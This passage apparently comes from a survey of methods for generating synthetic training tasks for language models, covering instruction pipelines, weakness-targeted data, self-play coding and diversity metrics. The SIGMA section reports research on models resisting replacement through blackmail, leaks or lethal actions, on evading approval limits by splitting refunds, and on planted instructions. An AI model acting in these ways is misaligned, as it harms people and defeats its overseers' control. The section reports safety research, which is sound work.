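4. Another small model fills in the blanks from the document and assembles an answer, at least 80% of which has to be copied from the document.
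5. A judge model scores every pair from 1 to 5, and only those with a 4 or 5 stay in.

For example, an article that teaches doctors to write clearer notes fits a template that asks for guidelines on writing some type of document. The filled-in template asks for guidelines on writing a medical note. Matching a document to a template can also lose what was interesting about the document. In one mailing-list message, a woman with diabetes complains that she was told to floss several times a day when she has no time for it. The pipeline turned this into "what effects does diabetes have?", a question that thousands of other pages would have produced.

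The pipeline produced about 1.08 billion instructions from one large web corpus, with 4.3 million templates and an average of about 250 instructions per template. No template accounts for more than 0.09% of the total, though that is still almost a million instructions.

Patel and colleagues pretrained models on these pairs instead of ordinary text. The table compares models with 1.8 billion parameters, each trained on about 300 billion tokens from the same source. MixEval combines questions from many academic benchmarks. The last column shows how often a GPT-4 judge preferred the FineInstructions model's answer to the answer from that row's model.

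| Training text | MixEval accuracy | FineInstructions win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original documents | 24.0% | 63.6% |
| Rephrased documents | 22.8% | 65.1% |
| Generated questions and answers | 27.1% | 76.1% |
| Mix of generated formats | 24.5% | 65.9% |
| FineInstructions | 33.0% | – |

On MixEval, this small model matched one with 7 billion parameters that had trained on the original documents. The comparison with original documents isn't quite fair, since training on them produces an ordinary base model. The other rows are a better test, and FineInstructions beat those too. However, the model trained on FineInstructions doesn't seem to have learned many more facts from the larger corpus. On TriviaQA, the part of MixEval with the most questions, it scored 20.9%, against 20.4% for the original documents. The largest gains were in reading comprehension and multiple-choice questions. On a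 smaller corpus of 23 billion tokens, repeated four times in training, the TriviaQA gain was larger, from 3.2% to 13.2%.

### Why rare tasks stay rare

As the pipeline processes more documents, it uses more of its templates, but ever more slowly. Patel and colleagues fitted a curve to this:

*y* = 16,891 *x*^0.24

Here *x* is the number of documents and *y* the number of distinct templates used at least once. Ten times as many documents give 10^0.24, or about 1.7, times as many templates. Doubling the number of templates takes 2^(1/0.24), or about 18, times as many documents. The chance that the next document adds a new template falls in proportion to *x*^−0.76, so after a tenfold increase in documents it is about a sixth of what it was.

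By the same rule, going from 4.3 million templates to all 18 million would take roughly 390 times as many documents. For a corpus of 300 billion tokens, that means more than 100 trillion tokens, about the size Ge and colleagues give for the entire public web. This is only a rough guide, because at about three instructions per document, the rule predicts some 2 million templates for the full dataset instead of 4.3 million. Its ratios are therefore more useful than its absolute values.

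The pool already contains the rare tasks, because somebody once typed each of them. They stay unused because a rare template needs a particular kind of document, while a request for a summary fits nearly any document. Adding documents therefore mostly produces more instructions from templates already in use. A developer who wants the rare tasks would probably do better to start from an unused template and look for a document that fits it.

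The quarter of the templates that were used is also an unrepresentative sample of the pool. The programming and expert forums of StackExchange supplied about half of the original queries but at most 1% of the final instructions, while GooAQ, a collection of search-engine questions, supplied about a seventh of the queries and half of the instructions. Only 0.25% of the final instructions are about code. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that complex templates are hard to match and fill. A forum post about a particular bug tends to be more complex than a search-engine question.

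### What each source leaves out

Topic lists favour subjects that people have written a lot about. Xu and colleagues admit this bias and warn that their method may overlook new or niche subfields. This is likely because the model names the first keywords, later ones come from earlier ones, and even the search for passages starts from keywords already on the list. A subject that the model doesn't connect with any of these keywords can't get onto the list.

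*TreeSynth* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tries to rule out such gaps by having a model divide a field into branches that don't overlap and together cover the whole field. The model might split mathematics problems into those with integers and those with fractions, check what is missing, and add decimals and percentages. It then divides each branch in the same way and writes tasks for the smallest ones. This gave up to 45.2% more diversity than other methods, but the branches still cover only what the model can name.

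A topic also doesn't determine what someone wants done about it. DS²-Instruct could write a thousand exam questions on consumer law without once asking for a letter of complaint to a shop. Personas are better at this, since people have purposes, but they lead to stereotyped requests. A paediatric nurse might want help complaining about a faulty kettle, but a generator that has to guess what a paediatric nurse would ask will probably write about injections. Persona Hub infers some personas, like the beggar, only from their relationships to others, so both the persona and the request are guesses.

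Tasks drawn from documents leave out work whose result nobody has published. FineInstructions can include a question about a buyer's rights, because many pages explain them. A request to reply to three particular emails from a shop could hardly appear, because four fifths of the reply would have to be in the document already. A model classified only 6.4% of the instructions as requests to do something, such as write a critique, rather than to provide information, whereas OpenAI's customers mostly wanted writing and brainstorming.

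### Starting from the question and searching for the answer

*SearchInstruct* (Barati, Amiri and Faili, 2025) reports this gap in Matina, a Persian language model. Its developers had trained it partly on questions generated from documents, and it did badly when people asked it to imagine a scenario or recommend something that fitted their personal constraints. For example, a traveller may describe a budget and a free week and ask for an itinerary, but websites seldom contain such requests.

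So the team reversed the order and had people write questions of the missing kinds first, sometimes with a model's help, about Iranian cooking and travel. One question asks how to rescue a stew that came out too sour. A model then wrote variations on these questions and turned each into a search query. A program retrieved pages from the web or another source, and a model wrote an answer from those pages. After each of three rounds, the team looked for remaining weaknesses and wrote new questions for them, ending up with 8,932 examples on cooking and 7,560 on tourism. Five people who hadn't written any of the starting questions then tested the old and new models on 100 questions of their own, without knowing which model was which. The new model did clearly better in the areas where the old one had been weak.

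Searching the web also helps with tasks that need current facts. Keywords and personas don't supply these facts, and a stored collection of web pages has nothing published after it was collected. Barati and colleagues used recent pages to update Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, on political changes. They had a second model correct Gemma's outdated answers, changing as few words as possible, and then used preference training to make Gemma favour the corrected versions.

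Afterwards Gemma correctly named Masoud Pezeshkian as president of Iran, but it couldn't give accurate information about his earlier posts, which weren't in the training examples. Its average on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.9% to 66.9%, with drops in all four subject groups. Barati and colleagues don't consider the drop significant, but two points is a noticeable loss for a narrow set of updates.

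## How can a model find the scenarios in which it fails?

SearchInstruct looked for its model's weaknesses by hand after each round of training. A developer can automate that search by having the model attempt every new task and keeping those it struggles with.

A task that the model always solves, or never solves, teaches it little, since GRPO needs answers with different scores. If the model solves a task with probability *p* and writes eight answers, the chance of getting at least one success and one failure is

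1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸

This is 99% for a task the model solves half the time, 57% for one it solves 90% of the time, and 8% for one it solves either 99% or 1% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning is less symmetrical, because an example the model would have written anyway changes almost nothing, but the model can still learn from a task it never solves if the right answer comes from another source.

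### Alignment dilemmas from a list of threats

Situations in which a model would act against its developers' intentions are hard to find because they may be rare in ordinary use and no simple program can score the outcome. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) had a model write such situations for its own training. The model, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B, was given a specification of how it should behave, adapted partly from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. It was also given a short guide with 12 domains, such as medicine, education and creative writing, and three threat models, which are sources of bad behaviour. These are a user with harmful intentions, outside text (such as an email or a web page) that may contain planted instructions, and the model's own temptation to protect its goals or avoid oversight.

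For each threat model, the model writes behavioural contrasts before it writes scenarios. Each contrast sets an honest action against a dishonest alternative in at most a dozen words and without any setting, such as "Reports the error at once vs waits until someone asks". The prompt includes the contrasts so far and an instruction to return a short list if the model can only produce paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues chose this order to get variety in the decisions, because a model that starts from settings can easily write the same dilemma for a hospital, a school and a bank.

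A program then distributes the contrasts across the domains, and the model turns each one into a situation of a sentence or two. A separate call to the model removes unsuitable and repeated situations, leaving 935 seed scenarios. Finally, the model, working as an agent, develops each seed eight times, using a different section of the specification each time. Each run should produce a pair of tasks that differ in one fact that changes the right answer. Of the 7,480 runs, 7,137 produced an acceptable pair, giving 14,274 prompts.

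### One refund, two right answers

In one published pair, an assistant that manages research data gets approval to combine old and new measurements. In one version the project lead also lets it keep the old data for later use, and in the other the approval covers a single analysis. A pair in the same style could concern the broken kettle:

> You handle refunds for a shop, which rates you on how quickly you close disputes. A customer wants £80 back for a kettle that broke within a week. The manager's instructions let you approve refunds of up to £100. What would you do, and why?

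In the second version the limit is £50, and everything else stays the same.

| | Limit of £100 | Limit of £50 |
|---|---|---|
| Right action | Pay the refund | Ask the manager to approve it |
| One criterion | Approves the £80 without asking for further permission | Pays nothing until the manager approves |
| Tempting mistake | Refers the case to the manager to be safe | Splits the refund into two payments of £40 |

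A model that always asks the manager fails the first version, so it can't do well through caution alone.

For each task the agent also writes five to eight pass-or-fail criteria, one good answer and two bad ones. The same model then runs three checks on the pair:

1. The good answer must meet every criterion, and each bad answer must fail the criteria listed for it.
2. Neither the criteria nor the good answer may contradict the specification.
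3. The model answers the prompts without seeing the specification, and at least one answer must miss a criterion.

If a check fails, the agent gets an explanation and can revise the pair until it runs out of submissions. The third check, for difficulty, is crude because it uses only one answer per prompt. If the model handles each version correctly 90% of the time, the pair still has a 19% chance of counting as difficult, and each revision gives it another chance to pass.

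For reinforcement learning, the model grades its own answers with the product of two rewards:

*R* = *R*rubric × *R*spec

*R*rubric is the share of the task's criteria that the answer meets, and *R*spec is the share of the relevant sections of the specification that it follows. An answer that meets five of six criteria and follows three of four sections scores 5/6 × 3/4, or 0.625. For supervised fine-tuning, the model is given the specification and writes 16 answers to each prompt. A program discards any that violate the specification and keeps the one that meets the most criteria. The training example leaves out the specification, so the model has to learn to behave that way without it.

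### What the training changed

Zhang and colleagues tested the result mainly on two benchmarks in which the model acts as an agent. AgentHarm measures how far a model uses its tools to carry out harmful requests, and how well it does on harmless requests that need the same tools. Agentic Misalignment puts the model in charge of email at a fictional company, where it learns that it will soon be replaced and has a chance to blackmail someone, leak information or cause a death.

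The Deliberative Alignment and Constitutional AI baselines used 14,976 prompts that the same model had written directly from the domains and threat models, without contrasts, pairs or checks. For Deliberative Alignment, the model answered these prompts with the specification in its context and was trained on the answers. For Constitutional AI, it criticized and revised its answers before training on them. STAR-1 is a public set of safety examples made with help from stronger models. Lower numbers in the table are better, except for harmless tasks.

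| Version | AgentHarm, harmful tasks | AgentHarm, harmless tasks | Agentic Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.6 | 76.6 | 79.1 |
| STAR-1 | 16.3 | 65.3 | 27.2 |
| Constitutional AI | 26.0 | 78.3 | 35.3 |
| Deliberative Alignment, fine-tuning | 15.5 | 71.8 | 11.6 |
| SIGMA, fine-tuning | 14.8 | 76.7 | 3.8 |
| Deliberative Alignment, reinforcement learning | 16.4 | 74.8 | 25.1 |
| SIGMA, reinforcement learning | 14.9 | 76.9 | 9.0 |

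The model trained only on single questions about what it would do, yet it behaved better when it had to make real choices over many steps. That transfer is impressive, but the themes weren't new to the model, because the third threat model, a temptation to protect its goals, almost describes Agentic Misalignment.

SIGMA's lead over Deliberative Alignment is narrower than it looks. On harmful tasks, the difference between 14.8 and 15.5 is well within the margin of error of about four points. The gap on Agentic Misalignment is real but comes almost entirely from the blackmail scenario, where the model fine-tuned with SIGMA misbehaved 9% of the time and the one fine-tuned with Deliberative Alignment 30%. In the other two scenarios, both stayed below 3%. The benchmark runs each scenario 300 times, so its numbers are precise but cover only three situations. SIGMA also trained on the best of 16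 answers to each prompt, while the baseline trained on a single answer, so the scenarios may not explain all of SIGMA's lead.

More tasks from the same seeds added little. Fine-tuning on one pair per seed already reduced the Agentic Misalignment rate to 9.8%. Two pairs per seed reduced it to 1.1%, and eight reduced it to 3.8%. The improvement also depended on the model reasoning before it acted, since the fine-tuned model's rate rose from 3.8% to 38.4% with reasoning switched off.

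Training made the model worse at some other tasks. The fine-tuned version fell from 85.2% to 82.0% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 86.8% to 84.7% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The version trained with reinforcement learning did better on both, but it followed all the instructions in a prompt 88.4% of the time, down from 91.5%. These losses are small, but the training data included nothing to preserve those abilities.

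### Can one model design, check and judge?

SIGMA uses one model to write the dilemmas, check them and grade the answers. If that model misreads the specification, the same misreading can affect every step.

Other companies' models graded the final tests (GPT-4o for AgentHarm and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for Agentic Misalignment), so the gains aren't just the model approving of its own style. The checks also seem to help. When Zhang and colleagues trained on the agent's first drafts, before any feedback, the Agentic Misalignment rate rose from 9.0% to 20.3%. Again, the difference came entirely from the blackmail scenario, and the score on harmful tasks barely changed.

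The experiments with the rewards support the method less well. With the specification reward alone, the harm score was 26.7, above the original model's 22.6, although the difference is within the margin of error. The Deliberative Alignment baseline for reinforcement learning used the same reward on the simpler prompts and reached 16.4. So without the specific criteria, the elaborate dilemmas did worse on this measure than the simpler prompts. With the criteria alone, the harm score fell to 16.1, but Agentic Misalignment didn't improve. A judge can probably apply "pays nothing until the manager approves" more reliably than a general section on acting within limits, but the general section covers mistakes that the criteria leave out.

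None of these experiments compares the model's reading of the specification with anyone else's, so they can't reveal a misreading shared by all the roles it plays. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method amplifies the model's interpretation and could reinforce flawed values in the specification. The model does follow the specification closely. When the researchers removed the chapter on helpfulness, the score on harmless tasks fell from 76.6 to 66.8.

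### Diagnosing weak skills

SIGMA needs people to name the threats, but for skills such as algebra, a model's own mistakes can determine what it practises next. Luo and colleagues, whose experiments with Self-Instruct had brought only small gains, built KITE on this idea.

KITE first identifies which skills are weak. A language model tags each training problem with the skills it requires, and the model in training attempts all the problems. KITE then uses DINA, a formula from educational testing, to estimate which skills the model has mastered. DINA assumes that a student solves a problem with probability 0.9 if they have every skill it requires, and with probability 0.1 otherwise.

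Luo and colleagues used this to compare Llama 3 8B before and after training on problems it had written itself. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model improved at skills where it was already strong, such as money and finance, and got worse at weak ones, such as algebra and scheduling. They call this a polarization of competence and found the same pattern on three other datasets. Their explanation is that a model given no guidance mostly writes problems of the kinds it already does well, so its strong skills get most of the practice.

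The size of the effect is hard to judge, partly because DINA exaggerates differences. For problems that need a single skill, each correct answer multiplies the odds of mastery by nine and each mistake divides them by nine. Starting from even odds, a model that answers 52 of 100 problems correctly ends up with odds of 6,561 to 1 (9⁴ to 1) in favour of mastery, and one that answers 48 correctly ends up with the same odds against it. A small change in accuracy can therefore look like the gain or loss of a whole skill. The exaggeration is smaller for problems that need several skills, but the profiles are still better evidence of the direction of change than of its size. Luo and colleagues call the scores a heuristic, and no expert validated the skill tags.

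### From a weak skill to a useful question

KITE next prompts the model for new questions on each skill with an estimated mastery below 0.3. To get past stock questions, it changes how the model samples. If a token has probability *q* and is the *r*-th most likely, its chance of selection becomes proportional to

*q* · *r*^α

with α set to 0.75. The most likely token has rank 1, so its weight stays the same, while the tenth gets multiplied by 10^0.75, or 5.6. If the first was ten times as likely as the tenth, it is now only 1.8 times as likely. The boost keeps growing further down the list, and the thousandth token's weight increases 178-fold, so some of the 2,000 questions from each round are bound to be strange.

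KITE then selects 500 of them by how uncertain the model is. The model answers each question ten times, and a program compares the meanings of the answers, giving more weight to those the model finds probable. It puts the weighted similarities into a matrix *A* and calculates

*U* = −log tr(*A*²)

where tr adds up the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, and ten equally probable answers with nothing in common give log 10. KITE keeps questions from the middle 60% of the scores, so it can aim for medium difficulty without an answer key.

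A question that the model gets wrong in the same way every time also scores 0, so KITE throws it out. Luo and colleagues accept this because they think the model can learn little from such questions. That is a strange choice, since the next step would have corrected the mistake. In that step, gpt-5-mini, a stronger model from OpenAI, checks the answer to each selected question and rewrites it if necessary.

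Each round of training starts again from the original model and uses all the data so far, including the human-written problems. The table shows average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks after five rounds. CDS is an earlier method that also targets weak skills but doesn't select by uncertainty.

| Model | Before training | Human-written data only | CDS | KITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 71.1 | 71.9 | 71.8 | 72.9 |
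| Qwen3 1.7B | 59.5 | 60.7 | 60.9 | 61.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.3 | 47.5 | 47.6 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.4 | 44.5 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.2 | 58.4 | 58.4 | 59.2 |

KITE's advantage over human-written data is a point or less. On GPQA, whose test set has 198 questions, the larger Qwen model's advantage is one question. However, KITE had the highest average for all five models, which is unlikely to be luck. Targeting weak skills seems to matter most. Without it, the average for Llama 3 8B fell from 45.2 to 43.2, slightly below the untrained model's, while removing the rank-based sampling lowered it by only 0.3 points. Luo and colleagues didn't repeat the diagnosis after training with KITE, so it's unclear whether the weak skills improved.

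It is also unclear how much of the gain came from gpt-5-mini. The other methods for generating data also had its help, and Self-Instruct still did worse than human-written data on every model, so corrected answers can't be the whole explanation. But a stronger model's answers probably help most on the questions KITE looks for. The results are good evidence about which questions to send to a stronger model, but weaker evidence that a model can improve on its own.

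### Coding tasks that keep pace with the model

Tests can check what a program does, so coding tasks don't need a stronger model to mark the answers. In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on tasks that a separate model wrote between rounds of training. The task-writing model starts from a snapshot of a real software project and produces a description of a change, a reference solution and hidden tests. The hidden tests must fail on the original code and pass with the solution, and the project's existing tests must keep passing.

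The latest version of the small model then attempted each task several times. In the first four rounds, the target success rate was one half. Tasks that missed the target were revised or discarded.

Sometimes a revision changes only the task's description. One task involved finding the shortest interval that contains a given share of the data. When the description left out whether the endpoints count, the model never passed the tests. It always passed when the description named the faulty part of the code and quoted the error message. When the description defined the interval exactly but didn't point to the fault, the model passed half the time. The first version was hard only because information was missing, and we can't tell from the success rate alone whether a task is hard for that reason or because it demands more skill.

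Each of the five rounds used about 300 new tasks. The share of problems solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, rose from 39.4% to 49.1%, 53.1%, 56.7%, 59.1% and finally 61.5%. That is an excellent result for a model with 4 billion parameters. (An earlier change helped even more: a simpler set of tools had raised the untrained model from 8.3% to 37.2%.)

These results don't isolate the effect of the difficulty target. For comparison, Kim and colleagues trained the model on about 300 real tasks and reached 48.0%, about the same as after the first round. But they had chosen these tasks by difficulty too, so the comparison only shows that generated tasks can be as good as real ones. The fifth round doesn't isolate the effect either, because after a first attempt brought weaker gains, the team both lowered the target to a success rate of at most one half and switched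 to a stronger task writer. The mix of tasks also changed, with bug fixes falling from 85% of the first batch to 41% of the last.

Training on tasks near the edge of a model's ability also does little to preserve what it already does well. Over the rounds, the model lost the ability to solve some earlier tasks and almost stopped making several tool calls at once. In a separate experiment, the team restored this behavior with examples from the second round, but the model's score on SWE-bench Verified fell by about two points.

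### Bugs that a model plants for itself

In self-play, the model being trained also writes the tasks. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, used one 32-billion-parameter model from Meta both to plant bugs and to repair them. Their system gets copies of real software projects but no bug reports, preselected tests or instructions for running tests.

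In the first role, the model works out how to run the project's tests, breaks the code and weakens the tests so that they no longer catch the bug. A program checks that the bug makes working tests fail and that every file the model changed contributes to the bug. In the second role, the model sees only the missing parts of the tests and has to make the full tests pass again. If a repair fails, the resulting code becomes a new bug to fix.

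Planting a bug earns a reward that depends on *s*, the share of repair attempts that succeed:

- −1 if the bug fails the program's checks
- −0.8 if *s* is 0 or 1
- 1 − 1.8*s* otherwise

The best bug is therefore one that the model can repair, but rarely. In practice the system has to estimate *s* from a few attempts. If each of eight attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the expected reward for a valid bug works out as

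1 − 1.8 [*p* + (1 − *p*)⁸]

This is highest, at 0.37, when *p* is about 0.26. It is still 0.24 when *p* is 0.15 and 0.25 when *p* is 0.4, so bugs of quite different difficulty get similar rewards.

The model improved by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark. Throughout training, it outperformed a version trained on human-written issues and tests from the same projects. Training on a fixed set of earlier bugs also did worse, so continuing to write new bugs helps. But when Wei and colleagues used a reward that only checked whether a bug was valid, the results were almost as good. They suspect that a single noisy number is too little to learn from, and that tasks of the wrong difficulty waste computation without doing harm. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) makes a related point about questions in ordinary language,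 where a task writer can earn such a reward without learning what makes a question hard.

The instructions for planting bugs made a clearer difference. When simply asked for a bug, the model tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. It learned more when instructed to remove large pieces of code, and most when some prompts also had it undo changes from the project's history. Self-play still depended on people to describe what an interesting bug looks like.

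Some systems don't use real projects either. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a model proposes tasks, solves them and learns from both, with only a programming environment to check the results. Wei and colleagues doubt that a model can learn very much this way, since a person alone with a Python interpreter could master Python but would never learn what real software contains. Self-play can also be unstable. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) tested it on predicting the output of short programs, and removing the filter on proposed tasks led to irreversible collapse whatever the reward. According to *R-Diverse* (2026), R-Zero, a self-play system for reasoning, typically stops improving or gets worse after three rounds.

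Collapse isn't inevitable. In *Search Self-play* (2025), the model wrote questions that require searching for information, and they got harder while their topics stayed balanced. With a harsher reward, however, the model stopped writing valid questions. Its score for answering questions still rose, but this was misleading because the model was overfitting to a pool of questions.

### Failures that nobody looks for

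*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) warns that task writers favour clean, familiar problems over rare and demanding ones, such as those that depend on a subtle metaphor. A list of threats widens the search, but only to the threats its writers could foresee. SIGMA's threat models cover hostile users, planted instructions and a model's own bad motives, but not a harmless user whose situation the model misjudges. For example, a confused customer might ask for the same refund every day for a week, and a model could politely explain each time that the shop has already paid, without ever suggesting that the customer ask a relative for help.

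Sometimes the right task comes up but the judge misses the failure. In SIGMA, for example, a model that wrongly believes buyers lose all their rights after thirty days could write that belief into the criteria, and its own answer would then pass. Tests for code have gaps too. Only 28% to 38% of the requirements in Kim and colleagues' task descriptions, depending on the round, matched any of the tests that graded the solution, so a program could ignore many of the others and still pass.

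## How is the diversity of a task set measured, and does more of it help?

All the methods so far are meant to produce varied tasks, but tasks can vary in wording, topic, or the skills they require. A set can vary a lot in one of these ways and little in another, as in these three sets of a thousand tasks each.

| Set | Wording | Topics | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for a chicken soup recipe, each phrased differently | High | Low | Low |
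| The price after a 20% discount on a kettle, a coat, a train ticket and so on, all phrased alike | Low | High | Low |
| One dispute over a kettle: summarize the emails, translate them, work out the last day for a return, draft a complaint and so on | High | Low | High |

*Prismatic Synthesis* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared two sets of 100,000 mathematics problems, both written by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The prompts for the first set drew on 10,000 example problems but only 100 personas. The prompts for the second drew on 100 example problems and 10,000 personas, which gave many stories around few kinds of reasoning. The team fine-tuned a small model separately on 10,000 problems from each set and tested it on unfamiliar benchmarks. It reached 55% of the accuracy of a reference model trained on a far larger pool when it used the first set, and 38% when it used the second. This suggests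 that personas can't make up for a shortage of different problems. It doesn't show that personas are useless, because the first set also drew on a hundred times as many example problems.

### Words, distances and tags

The measures that take the least compute compare words. One is ROUGE-L, which Self-Instruct uses to filter out near-copies. Others calculate the share of word sequences that are distinct, or how far a compression program can shrink the text. These measures are good at finding copies, but the soup requests would score as diverse on all of them.

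Counting the different pairs of a verb and its object comes a little closer to measuring the task itself, but a high count can hide repetition. DS²-Instruct (Xu et al.) found 1,630 different pairs in its competition mathematics questions. The pairs occurred 6.2 times on average, with a standard deviation of 149. A single pair that occurred about 6,000 times would produce those figures if the rest occurred two or three times each. The dataset had about 6,000 questions, so nearly all of them may share one stock phrase.

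An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers and is meant to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The usual similarity score for two texts is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and near 0 if the texts are unrelated. A developer can measure the diversity of a task set by averaging the distance between lists over all pairs of tasks.

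Developers can measure diversity by sorting tasks into groups, then counting the groups or checking how evenly the tasks are spread across them. To form the groups, a program clusters the tasks' embeddings, or a language model labels each task with tags such as "percentages" or "complaint letter". Tags can describe skills as well as topics. As with coverage, the count depends on how finely someone divides the tasks.

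### The Vendi score

Average distance is a flawed measure because it hardly rises when an already varied set gains many more kinds of task. Suppose a set consists of *m* equally large groups, with identical tasks inside each group and nothing in common between groups. The average distance is then 1 − 1/*m*, which is 0.9 for ten groups and 0.99 for a hundred.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that would give 10 and 100 instead. They adapted it from ecology, where researchers express the diversity of a habitat as an effective number of species. For *n* tasks, the developer fills an *n*-by-*n* matrix *K* with the similarity of every pair, including a 1 for each task paired with itself. The eigenvalues of *K*/*n*, written λ₁ to λₙ, are never negative and add up to 1. Roughly speaking, each is the share of the set that lies along one independent direction of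 variation. The Vendi score is the exponential of their entropy:

exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

where a λ of 0 contributes nothing.

If four tasks are all unrelated, *K* has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so *K*/4 has four eigenvalues of 1/4. Their entropy is log 4, and the score is 4. If the four tasks are two pairs of duplicates, *K* contains two 2-by-2 blocks of ones. Each block has eigenvalues 2 and 0, which become 1/2 and 0 after division by 4. The entropy is log 2, and the score is 2. The table shows three more cases.

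| Four tasks | Eigenvalues of *K*/4 | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| All unrelated | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 4 |
| Two pairs, with a similarity of 0.5 within each pair | 3/8, 3/8, 1/8, 1/8 | 3.5 |
| Two pairs of duplicates | 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0 | 2 |
| Three copies of one task and one unrelated task | 3/4, 1/4, 0, 0 | 1.8 |
| Four copies of one task | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |

The developer chooses the similarity function, so the same formula can measure variety in wording, topics or skills. A poorly chosen function gives a precise score for a kind of variety the developer didn't intend to measure.

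In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) compared 21 diversity scores computed from embeddings. They built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences and changed one property at a time: the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread over them, or how far apart the topics were. They then measured how well each score's ranking of the sets correlated with the correct order, with 1 being a perfect match. Graph Entropy, which builds a network from the embeddings, had the highest average correlation, 0.88, and the Vendi score reached 0.77. Average distance, the most popular of the 21, did much worse on these sentences than on simulated data, and they advise against using it.

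No score responded to only one of the three properties, so a developer who sees a score rise can't tell which of them changed. The results for individual scores also varied with the embedding model. And the benchmark tests only whether a score detects variety, not whether that variety is useful in training.

### Measuring how examples change the model

Jung and colleagues approached that question through gradients. An example's gradient shows how each of a model's parameters would have to change to make the example's response more probable. If *g*(*z*) is the gradient for example *z*, a small training step on *z* reduces the error on another example *z*′ by an amount roughly proportional to

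*g*(*z*) · *g*(*z*′)

This product is large when the two gradients point the same way, and training on one example then teaches the model much of what the other would. A set whose gradients point in many directions should therefore prepare a model for more kinds of test.

Their measure, G-Vendi, takes three steps:

1. A small model with half a billion parameters computes the gradient for each example, and a program scales it to length 1.
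2. A random projection compresses each gradient to 1,024 numbers while roughly preserving the products between them.
3. The program calculates the Vendi score with those products as the similarities.

G-Vendi may predict results better than text similarity because it depends on what the model would learn from the solution. Two problems with different stories but the same calculation should move the parameters in much the same direction. In the comparison of many problems with many personas, the persona set had a slightly higher ordinary Vendi score on embeddings (24.5 against 22.0), but the many-problems set had a higher G-Vendi score (63.2 against 51.9) and trained the better model.

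The team then drew 300 training sets of fixed sizes from pools of generated examples and trained a model on each. The table shows how well each measure's ranking of the sets matched the models' ranking on unfamiliar benchmarks. The second task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

| Measure | Mathematics | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| G-Vendi | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Evenness of skill tags | 0.81 | – |
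| Vendi score on embeddings | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Average distance between embeddings | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Variety of two-word sequences | 0.74 | 0.66 |

Even counting two-word sequences worked fairly well here, probably because the sets came from one pool and some were deliberately narrow. Telling two decent datasets apart is harder. Mistakes could also raise a dataset's G-Vendi score, because a wrong solution can produce an unusual gradient.

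### When more diversity helped

In these experiments, 10,000 varied examples often beat 100,000 less varied ones on unfamiliar benchmarks. On test questions of the same kind as the seed problems, the amount of data mattered more. Very low diversity hurt performance there too, but above a certain level, more diversity brought no reliable gain. So diversity seems most valuable when a developer doesn't know what kinds of tasks the model will be given.

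Diversity also affects how much data can be generated before results stop improving. With plain example-based prompts, results levelled off at 50,000 to 100,000 mathematics problems. Persona prompts did best below 5,000 problems but then levelled off at about the same accuracy as plain prompts. Jung and colleagues clustered the existing problems by gradient and kept a new problem only if it fell into a sparse cluster. With this method, results kept improving beyond 100,000 problems.

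Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Macro to Micro*, looked at general instructions instead. They started from 117,000 prompts and had one model rewrite all the responses to keep answer quality as even as possible. They then selected sets of equal size with more or less variety of a given kind and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on each. The table shows the change in score from the least to the most varied set, estimated from a line fitted to the results. A score of 50 means that a judge model rated the answers as equal to those of a model trained on 10,000 random examples.

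| What varied | 10,000 examples | 20,000 examples | 30,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics of the instructions | +2.4 | +1.7 | +1.5 |
| Tags of the instructions | +4.9 | +3.8 | +2.1 |
| Tokens in the instructions | −5.5 | −2.8 | −1.8 |
| Tokens in the responses | +5.4 | +6.7 | +10.1 |

More topics and tags helped a little, but more varied wording in the instructions did harm. Li and colleagues suspect that a model needs to see the same phrases repeatedly to learn what they mean. Another possible reason is that selecting for unusual tokens brings in badly written prompts.

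The large gains from variety in the responses are somewhat uncertain. Longer responses contain more distinct tokens, and models trained on longer responses scored higher, so length could have explained the gains. The team repeated the test with all responses at around 500 tokens, and the gain remained. But when they counted whole words instead of the model's own tokens, they no longer found a clear relationship, which is odd if a richer vocabulary helps.

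Quality is hard to separate from diversity in all of these experiments. Rare tasks are more likely to be strange or to have wrong answers, so a more varied set may also be lower in quality, and a strict quality filter may remove the rare tasks first. Having one model write every answer makes the style uniform, but that model still makes more mistakes on some tasks than on others. Good examples can also compensate for less variety. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) selects training examples that work well as demonstrations in a prompt. Its results got worse without either of the steps that keep the selection varied, but training on the selected examples still beat training on the full dataset.

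### Would a second generator help?

If one model keeps writing the same kinds of task, adding tasks from another may help less than expected, because different models often give similar answers to open-ended requests such as "write a new task".

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests from WildChat. Within a single model, the average similarity between answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, it was still 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river. The 50 most similar answers to each request came from about eight different models on average.

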